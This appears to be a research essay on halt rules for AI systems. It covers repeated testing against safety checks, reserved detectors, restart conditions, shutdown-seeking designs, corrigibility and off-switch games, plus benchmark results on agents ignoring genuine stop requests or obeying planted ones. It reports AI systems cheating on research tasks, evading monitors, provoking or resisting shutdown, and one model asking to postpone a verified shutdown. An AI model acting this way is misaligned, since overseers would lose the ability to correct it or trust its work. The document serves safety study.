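The proposal relies on "largely-independent" checks. According to the proposal, about half a dozen good ones should be enough, because no model of this ability could evade them all at once, and the process of revising and retesting will probably end after a fairly small number of attempts. Developers might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the checks much if they had excellent versions of all the proposed ones, but even a handful of attempts could be too many with only two or three checks.

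Whether the checks fail independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose each of six checks misses 30% of bad revisions. If the misses are independent, a bad revision passes all six with probability 0.3⁶, or 0.07%, and the chance that at least one of ten bad revisions passes is 0.7%. Now suppose that 5% of bad revisions have a fault that none of the checks can detect, while each check still misses 30% overall. The chance that at least one of the ten passes rises to 40%.

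In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) make this objection to layered safeguards in general, arguing that their success depends on how correlated their failures are. Developers can look for shared weaknesses by asking a team that knows all the checks to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes them. If the team succeeds, the checks need work. If it fails, this counts under the proposal as only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many ways.

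The proposal also concedes that reusing the same tests will gradually select for models that evade them, and that some misaligned models would actively try to do so. It says its assumptions are likely to start failing once systems reason much better than people, since such a system might find ways around the checks that no human tester had thought of. The checks would also send back some good models. If each of six independent checks has a 5% false-alarm rate, 26% of good models would fail at least one and lose part of an expensive training run.

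Repeated attempts don't always make a test unreliable. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude made more than 150 attempts to reduce deception in a small model, Gemma-2-2B, and closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks it was working on. Across the ten kinds of failure in the study, the best methods also worked on tests that Claude had never seen. But a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of Claude's research, and Anthropic would have had much less reason to trust the scores without the withheld tests.

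### Remedies and what they cost

#### Detectors that developers don't use

Anthropic keeps some of its audits and monitors out of training. When one of them finds a problem, staff build a simple test that recreates it, try out remedies on that test, and draw the training data from a source separate from both. Because the original detector was not used to develop the fix, staff can then use it to check whether the problem remains.

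Developers can't use a detector to guide their repairs if they hold it back. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott's post, argues that some detectors are more useful in training and others in reserve, and that the choice affects both the cost of retraining and the ability to measure alignment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) adds that the benefit of a reserved detector depends on how closely its failures match those of the detectors used in training. If they miss the same faults, testing the revised design with the reserved detector adds little information.

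Keeping detectors separate from training is also difficult. Anthropic discovered that a technical error had let the scoring software read the model's chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a review of the company's August risk report found that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training.

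Even a well-guarded detector becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers learn something about it from each result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that repeatedly choosing new hypotheses based on earlier results can fit them to the test data, and gives an algorithm that allows many such checks without this problem. A simple precaution is to tell developers only whether a design passed. They then learn much less about the detector than they would from a detailed report, but they also get less help in finding out why a design failed.

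#### Fresh test cases

Testing a revised design on new cases keeps it from passing just because its developers tuned it to the old ones. But ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, so ten rounds with new cases each time would require 2,990. New cases also won't reveal a fault that the detector can't recognise.

#### A limit on attempts

In the example where alignment may be easy or hard, a limit on attempts has these effects:

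| Attempts allowed | An aligned model proceeds | A misaligned model proceeds | No model proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 3 | 16% | 23% | 61% |
| 10 | 18% | 54% | 28% |
| No limit | 18% | 82% | 0% |

Going from three attempts to ten adds only two percentage points to the chance of getting an aligned model, but 31 points to the chance of releasing a misaligned one. Whether even a second attempt is worthwhile depends on how the harm of releasing a misaligned model compares with the benefit of getting an aligned one. A limit on attempts sometimes forces developers to abandon a project that one more revision would have fixed. Overseers also have to count revisions of the same design together, or developers could reset the count by renaming the next version.

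#### A correction for repeated testing

Overseers can instead make each test stricter. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a result known as the Bonferroni inequality. To keep the total chance of passing a bad design below 10% over ten attempts, it is therefore enough to allow a 1% miss rate on each. With the two bell curves from the earlier example, the price in false alarms is:

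| Attempts allowed | Miss rate on each attempt | Stop if the score is above | Good designs stopped on each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.65 | 5% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 1.10 | 14% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.60 | 27% |

Overseers don't have to divide the 10% allowance for misses equally among attempts. If they allow a 5.5% miss rate on the first attempt and 0.5% on each of the next nine, they stop 9% of good designs on the first attempt and 36% on each later one. Developers whose first design is good then face a fairly mild test.

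Clinical trials use similar corrections because each check of the results is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. University of Washington course slides describe a rule from 1971 that requires a difference of three standard errors to stop a trial early, compared with the usual 1.96 at the end.

The Bonferroni correction works no matter how the results are correlated, but only if the miss rate on each attempt is what the overseers think it is. If developers have trained the design against the test, the real miss rate could be close to 100%, and dividing the original 10% by the number of attempts won't help.

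#### Restart conditions

After a halt, everyone waiting for the system has a reason to accept a weak repair. Overseers can resist this pressure better if they decide before any halt what it will take to restart. They could specify

- what evidence will show that the developers have found the cause,
- which held-back test the revised design must pass, and with what score,
- how many attempts the developers get, and what happens after the last one,
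- who makes the decision, preferably someone outside the team that built the design.

The bumpers proposal contains part of such a rule. It lets developers retrain and try again after finding a likely cause of the warning sign, unless the sign also casts doubt on the checks themselves. An example would be a model reasoning carefully about how to evade several of them.

Conditions set early may not suit the fault that occurs. A required test might be irrelevant to it, or impossible to run, and a good design would stay halted for no benefit. Overseers should be able to change the conditions, but they should have to give a written reason and get approval from someone with no stake in the restart.

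### When overseers loosen the threshold instead

Overseers can also get a stopped design through by changing the rule. After an expensive halt, they may decide that the threshold was too strict, and they may be right. But they see more evidence of good designs being stopped than of bad ones getting through. In the earlier example, with 1% of designs bad and a threshold of 1.64, the rule stops about 50 good designs in every 1,000 and misses one bad one. People complain about the 50 immediately, but the missed design may go unnoticed for a long time.

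Suppose the overseers raise the score threshold from 1.64 to 2.64 in four equal steps, one after each round of complaints. False alarms fall from 50 per 1,000 designs to 4, and misses rise from 1 to 4. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 2.3, so the first steps improved the rule. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold is 1.5, and every step made the rule worse. The same change can be honest recalibration or an erosion of the rule, depending on why the overseers made it.

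A useful way to tell legitimate reasons for revising the rule from illegitimate ones is to ask whether the overseers would have accepted the reason before the halt. They would surely have agreed to adjust the threshold if new data showed a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of the planned 5%, but not because a halt cost $1 million a day if they had already used that figure to set the threshold. If the halt turns out to cost ten times their estimate, they have a legitimate reason to loosen the rule, provided they would also have tightened it if the cost had been a tenth of the estimate.

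Competition is harder to classify. The bumpers proposal says that judgements about ambiguous warning signs will have to consider competitors, and that deeper investigation makes more sense when others aren't already taking much greater risks. Overseers who write this into the rule at the start are being open about its limits. But if they first make this argument when their own model triggers the alarm, they are eroding the rule, because they could have foreseen competitors. Critics made much the same complaint when Anthropic revised its commitment to pause.

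People who want a system back can easily persuade themselves that they would always have accepted a convenient reason for changing the threshold. Overseers can guard against this by listing acceptable reasons in advance, or by asking someone to judge the new threshold without knowing which design tripped the old one. They can also apply the new threshold only to later designs. That would delay a good design if the old threshold was wrong, so the stopped design should still be able to restart by meeting its original conditions.

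## Is a design that always trips its halt condition worth anything?

Some designs trip their halt condition on every attempt, however often their developers revise them. There are two reasons to think such a design is worthless. First, it never runs to completion, so its direct value is the same as if the overseers had halted it at the start. Second, tripping the condition gives no information about the case at hand, because it would have happened anyway. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) makes the first point about an agent that shuts itself down as soon as it can, calling it fairly safe but not very useful.

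In a dense crowd, a robot's planning software may classify every path as unsafe, so the robot stops where it is. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites research in which robots didn't freeze completely until the crowd reached 0.55 people per square metre. A robot that always freezes in a busy station may therefore work well in a quiet corridor. Overseers who find that a design always trips its halt condition should check whether they have tested it in only one setting.

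The claim about information holds for a rule that stops every design, good or bad, but not for one that always stops one design and lets most others pass. In the earlier example, the first alarm raises the chance that a design is bad from 10% to 67%. Further alarms add little if the design does the same thing each time.

### Finding out why it always trips

A design may always trip its halt condition because the design is bad, because the detector is wrong, or because the condition is triggered by something the task requires. Suppose a company uses an agent to test the security of its own network, under a rule that halts any agent that tries to get past a login. The agent can't do its job without trying this, so even a perfect agent would trip the rule.

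*Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) describes a robot with a similar conflict in its instructions. The robot has to patrol every room but mustn't visit the porch unless it is carrying a hazardous item. If there is no such item to pick up, it can't obey both instructions. The paper's software picks out the few instructions that conflict, so people know which ones to change.

Several rules that are reasonable on their own can also conflict. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) gives the example of a robot with a safety check that forbids slightly risky areas, a timer that penalises detours and an energy manager that discourages it from starting to move. Together they can keep it from moving at all. A single badly set detector can have the same effect, for instance if its safety margins are so wide that they rule out every first step.

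Overseers can tell these causes apart by running designs that they already know to be good or bad through the same rule:

| Why the design always trips | Good designs on the same task | Good designs on other tasks | Bad designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design is bad | Most pass | Most pass | Most stopped |
| The detector stops everything | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| The condition conflicts with the task | Stopped | Most pass | Most stopped |

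For the network tester, a good design to compare against could be a trusted program that security staff already use for the same task. If the condition halts this program too but lets ordinary programming agents work, the condition conflicts with the task. The company could then change the condition to halt the agent only if it attacks a machine that isn't on an agreed list. Before relying on the new condition, the company should run an agent that attacks an unlisted machine, to check that the condition still stops bad designs.

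Testing a few good designs is enough to expose a detector that stops everything. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, the detector would stop three independent good designs in a row only about once in 8,000 tries. Bad designs can't reveal this fault, since a detector that stops everything stops them too. But if most bad designs pass while the detector keeps stopping the design in question, the detector is probably reacting to something other than harm.

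The good designs used to check a halt condition also need to resemble the design that keeps tripping it. The anomaly detector that flagged nearly all harmless Swahili requests would have passed a check that used only English requests, and overseers might then have concluded that Swahili speakers were misusing the system. If no similar design is known to be good, someone has to examine the stopped design's work directly.

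### What a stopped design leaves behind

A design that always trips its halt condition can still have direct value if it does useful work before it stops. An agent that trips the rule on the last of 500 translations has already finished 499. But a half-moved database may be worse than one that was never moved. Overseers can keep more of the value by dividing a task into pieces that are useful on their own and saving each one as the agent finishes it.

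Someone still has to check the work, because a bad agent may have damaged it before the alarm. The 499 translations therefore save time only if checking a translation is faster than making a new one. If checking takes half as long, they save at most half the time.

A stopped design can also provide evidence about other designs. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their training method has a serious fault. A model with the fault would always trip the halt condition, while a model without it would have a 1% chance of always tripping it. If the first small model always trips it, the chance that the method is faulty rises to 92%. The developers would want to know that before spending $10 million on a larger model trained the same way.

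If the detector is at fault, the developers learn that it needs repair before it stops other good designs, though they learn nothing about their training method. Either way, most of what they learn comes from the first few halts. Running the design another hundred times would be expensive and teach them very little.

### The option to run it later

A halted design may also be worth keeping because someone could develop a better test for it. Suppose a design has a 90% chance of being good, in which case it is worth 100. If it is bad, running it loses 2,000. The expected value of running it untested is

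0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110,

so the overseers should halt it, which is worth 0. This agrees with the cost-based threshold. A false alarm loses 100 and a miss loses 2,000, so they should halt any design with more than a 4.8% chance of being bad.

Now suppose they can buy a test for 5 that stops 90% of bad designs and 5% of good ones, and they run the design only if it passes. The expected value is

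0.9 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.10 × 2,000 − 5 = 85.5 − 20 − 5 = 60.5.

A design that passes has only about a 1.2% chance of being bad, which is below the threshold. The halted design was therefore worth 60.5 to anyone who could get this test, even though halting it was the right decision without one. The value depends on how good the test is:

| What the overseers do | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Run the design untested | −110 |
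| Halt it untested | 0 |
| Buy a test that stops everything | −5 |
| Buy a test with 60% detection and 5% false alarms | 0.5 |
| Buy a test with 90% detection and 5% false alarms | 60.5 |
| Buy a test with 96% detection and 12% false alarms | about 66 |
| Buy a perfect test | 85 |

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower the expected value of a decision. As Neth explains in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update correctly on what they learn. A test that costs money can lower the expected value, as the test that stops everything does. The overseers in the example should pay up to 65.5 for the test with 90% detection.

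The option is worth less if the test may never exist. If there is a 30% chance that someone develops the test, the option is worth about 18. Someone might also steal the design and run it untested. A 10% chance of this adds an expected loss of 11, which reduces the option's value to about 7. With that risk of theft, the overseers should delete the design if they think the chance of getting the test is below 18%.

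Waiting also reduces the value of the option if newer designs overtake the old one. If a good design would be worth only 50 by the time the test arrives, while a bad one would still lose 2,000, the option is worth 17.75. If a good design would be worth only 25, the test is no longer worth buying.

In *The Irrational Machine*, a robot never moves because each time it makes a new plan, waiting one more moment seems slightly better than committing to either of two paths. Overseers who keep a design on hold can make the same mistake if each month they find that waiting another month is cheaper than paying for a test. They should compare the cost of the test with the cost of the whole expected delay, and set a date to test the design or delete it.

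### Systems built to seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest giving an AI system shutdown as its only final goal and putting barriers in the way. To make the system useful, people would remove the barriers once it had completed tasks for them.

People would design the barriers so that a system with a dangerous ability could get past them without doing the tasks. If they were worried about hacking, for example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that the system could open itself only by breaking the codes. A system that couldn't hack would have to do the tasks to get access to the button. One that learned to hack would open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the ability on anything else.

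Goldstein and Robinson argue that giving a system the goal of shutting itself down has several advantages. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and developers could reward a system in training each time it pressed a shutdown button. Shutdown also ends the system's activity, whereas a system that wants to make 1,000 paperclips might make a million to be more certain that it had succeeded. And the goal serves as a tripwire for dangerous abilities, without anyone having to monitor the system for them.

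They also reply to the objection that a very capable system might shut down at once and be useless. In their view, an immediate shutdown would show that people weren't yet good enough at designing the barriers, and those people should be relieved that the system had no other goal. Such a shutdown is most useful as evidence the first time it happens. If every later version also shut down at once, the project would be safe but produce nothing.

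#### Shutdown safety valves

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea by giving the system a main goal of shutting down and a second goal of doing something useful if it can't. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is just strong enough that a system able to escape it would be worrying, and a shutdown button lies just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible.

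Every worrying ability should provide a quick way out of the inner sandbox. If developers worry that the system might gain unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can include puzzles about what people think and feel that are easier than manipulating a real person.

The valve shuts a system down when it escapes the inner sandbox, so the sandbox's strength sets the threshold for halting. A weak sandbox causes false alarms, because harmless systems escape and shut down before doing any work, while a strong one causes misses, because a system may become dangerous before it can get out. Unlike most tripwires, the valve gives the system no reason to avoid detection. Conitzer also sees an advantage in adding it to other safety methods, so that it acts only if they fail.

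The proposal has several weaknesses, many of which Conitzer discusses:

- A system might choose a destructive route to shutdown, or create other AI systems first to make sure that it stays off.
- It might spend its time trying to escape instead of working.
- People might come to depend on a system that one day finds a way to shut itself down.
- After a shutdown, developers might simply strengthen the inner sandbox and run the system again, which would defeat the purpose of the valve.
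- Training might give the system a different goal from the intended one.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of that last problem. If a system learns to value the steps towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself, it may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

Conitzer sketches a proof that the valve would prevent dangerous systems, under four strong assumptions. The first is that every dangerous set of abilities includes enough ability to escape the inner sandbox. The second is that developers test a system that can escape before they build a dangerous one, so abilities can't jump too far at once. The third is that the system that can escape shuts itself down immediately, and the fourth is that people then stop building stronger systems. If each assumption had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about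 41%.

#### Causing trouble to get switched off

A more serious objection is that a system seeking shutdown may misbehave so that people will shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, warned that it might do deliberate harm for this reason. The paper uses the word "corrigible" for a system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. It requires that the system

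- shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button,
- has no incentive to prevent this,
- has no incentive to cause it,
- builds only other systems that obey shutdown commands,
- otherwise pursues its normal goals.

Soares and colleagues show why it is hard to avoid both preventing and causing shutdown. They consider an agent that gets its normal value if nobody presses the button and a fixed value if someone does. Suppose the normal value is 10 and there is a 10% chance that someone presses the button. The agent can give up 0.2 of its normal value to raise that chance to 60%, perhaps by frightening people, or to lower it to zero. Its expected values are:

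| Value the agent gets from shutdown | Leave the button alone | Get people to press it | Keep people from pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 9.8 |

An agent leaves the shutdown button alone only when it values shutting down and continuing to run nearly equally. If it values shutdown too little, it prevents people from pressing the button, and if it values shutdown too much, it provokes them into pressing it. A system whose only goal is shutdown is an extreme version of the second case. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

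Goldstein and Robinson accept that such a system might manipulate people, but treat this as a design problem. They suggest a slow shutdown, which would cut a misbehaving system's computing power to a very low level without turning it off. Misbehaving would then be a worse way to reach shutdown than finishing the task. Developers could also use shutdown-seeking systems only to test their methods, then give the systems they release other goals, though the released systems would lack the tripwire.

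A slow shutdown could work for a system that makes disturbing pictures to annoy its users. It is less convincing for a system that can threaten a power grid, because people would have a strong reason to turn that system off as fast as possible. The system could predict this, so it might not believe a threat to shut it down slowly.

Even a small risk of this kind could outweigh the benefits. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of a bad design, suppose a shutdown valve stopped 70% of bad systems before they did harm and 2% of good ones before they did any work. Running the design with the valve would be worth about 28, compared with 0 for halting it. But if the goal of shutdown led 1.5% of otherwise good systems to cause a loss of 2,000 each, this benefit would disappear.

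Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the requirement that a system never cause its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown may be right when continuing to run would lead to catastrophe. This is a good reason to let a system report a fault and ask people to shut it down, but it doesn't justify harming people to make them act. Overseers could let a system request shutdown through an agreed channel while still training it not to provoke shutdown in other ways.

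Thorstad also warns that removing incentives around shutdown can make a system much less useful. One training method teaches agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so they choose one at random. If a short run would earn 1 coin and a long one 100, such an agent averages about 50, while an ordinary agent takes the long run and earns 100. Thorstad argues that before developers accept losses like this, they need more evidence for the usual arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown catastrophically.

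### When deferring to a person has value

A system that treats a person's decision as useful information doesn't have to seek or avoid shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that wants what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human always approves good actions and rejects bad ones, letting the human decide is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

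Neth illustrates this with an assistant that is considering an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, she approves 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding the bad bookings, just as the value of a test comes from the bad designs it stops.

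Now suppose the user refuses every proposal. Asking is worth 0, while booking without asking is still worth 10, so the assistant has a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out more generally that deferring has no advantage if the human's choice doesn't depend on the action's value. A halt rule that stops everything therefore loses good work, and it may also give cooperative agents an incentive to avoid the rule if they think their work is valuable and expect to be halted whatever they do.

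People's mistakes can remove the incentive too. In another of Neth's examples, the booking's value ranges from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of the user's answers were misheard, with yes and no swapped, the assistant would do better not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

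A less certain robot has a stronger incentive to defer, but it is also less useful if it has more doubt than the evidence justifies. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Neth adds that the incentive to defer may disappear in agents that give extra weight to the worst case, because they may avoid information that could mislead them.

Deferring can also fail when the human and the AI system know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a system that helps someone delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI system knows which of these the deletion program was written for. The four combinations are equally likely and have these values if the program runs:

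| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | 3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI system always asks, the person does best to approve on the new operating system and refuse on the old one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If it runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average is 1.75. Asking about new programs is worthwhile because running one on the wrong computer causes a crash. With old programs, the worst outcome is a small loss, and asking leads the person to refuse some that would have worked.

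The problem disappears if either the person or the AI system can tell the other everything relevant, since the one who is told can then decide alone. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information, but not all of it, can make the best AI system defer less. Overseers therefore can't assume that a slightly better-informed reviewer will make an approval rule work better.

### Rules that never trip

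Overseers learn nothing from a rule that never trips if it wouldn't trip for a bad design either. They can check this by running known bad designs through it. The rule's record may also reveal a fault. A rule meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate should stop about 50 of every 1,000 good designs, so if it has stopped none, it isn't working as intended, even if every design was safe.

There can be good reasons for a rule not to trip. Gao's web-agent monitor had too little data to set a threshold, and some of the robot monitors in the *RESCUE* study never raised an alarm because that minimised costs. A rule that never trips may also lead developers to fix faults before they submit a design. Testing a rule on known bad designs doesn't measure this effect, so before removing the rule, overseers should ask what developers changed because of it.

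AI models differ in how readily they stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into agents' tasks. In one test the requests were genuine, so the agent should have obeyed. In another, the researchers hid a request in a file or database result that the agent read during its work, and the agent should have ignored it. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the results were:

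| Model | Didn't stop for a genuine request | Stopped for a planted request | Didn't stop for a genuine request it could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 | 11.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 | 3.9% |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 | 0.3% |

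The models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests to stop were generally also the easiest to stop with planted ones. An attacker could halt Gemini's work by hiding a sentence in a file, while an operator who can't prove their identity might struggle to stop Qwen. DeepSeek did better than Grok on both measures, so the models differ in how well they tell genuine requests from planted ones, as well as in how readily they stop. The comparison is rough because the planted requests used only one of the six wordings in the test of genuine requests.

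When the researchers let agents check a request's digital signature, six of the seven models obeyed genuine requests more often. Fable went from ignoring 23% of them to ignoring none. But in one case, Kimi confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and still asked to postpone it because it hadn't submitted its finished work.

### When to halt everything or nothing

Either extreme can be the best rule if testing wouldn't change enough decisions to pay for itself. In the earlier example, a good design is worth 100, a bad one loses 2,000, and a test with 90% detection and 5% false alarms costs 5. If b is the share of bad designs, running everything is worth 100 − 2,100b per design, testing is worth 90 − 295b, and halting everything is worth 0. The best policy is therefore to

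- run every design untested if fewer than about 0.55% are bad,
- test them if the share is between about 0.55% and 30.5%,
- halt them all if more than about 30.5% are bad.

Without a test, overseers should run everything if fewer than 4.8% of designs are bad and halt everything otherwise. With a test that detects 90% of bad designs, they should halt everything only if more than 30.5% are bad. Raising the detection rate to 99%, at the same price and false-alarm rate, would raise that threshold to 78%. If half the designs are bad, overseers should therefore halt everything if they have the 90% test, but not if they have the 99% test.
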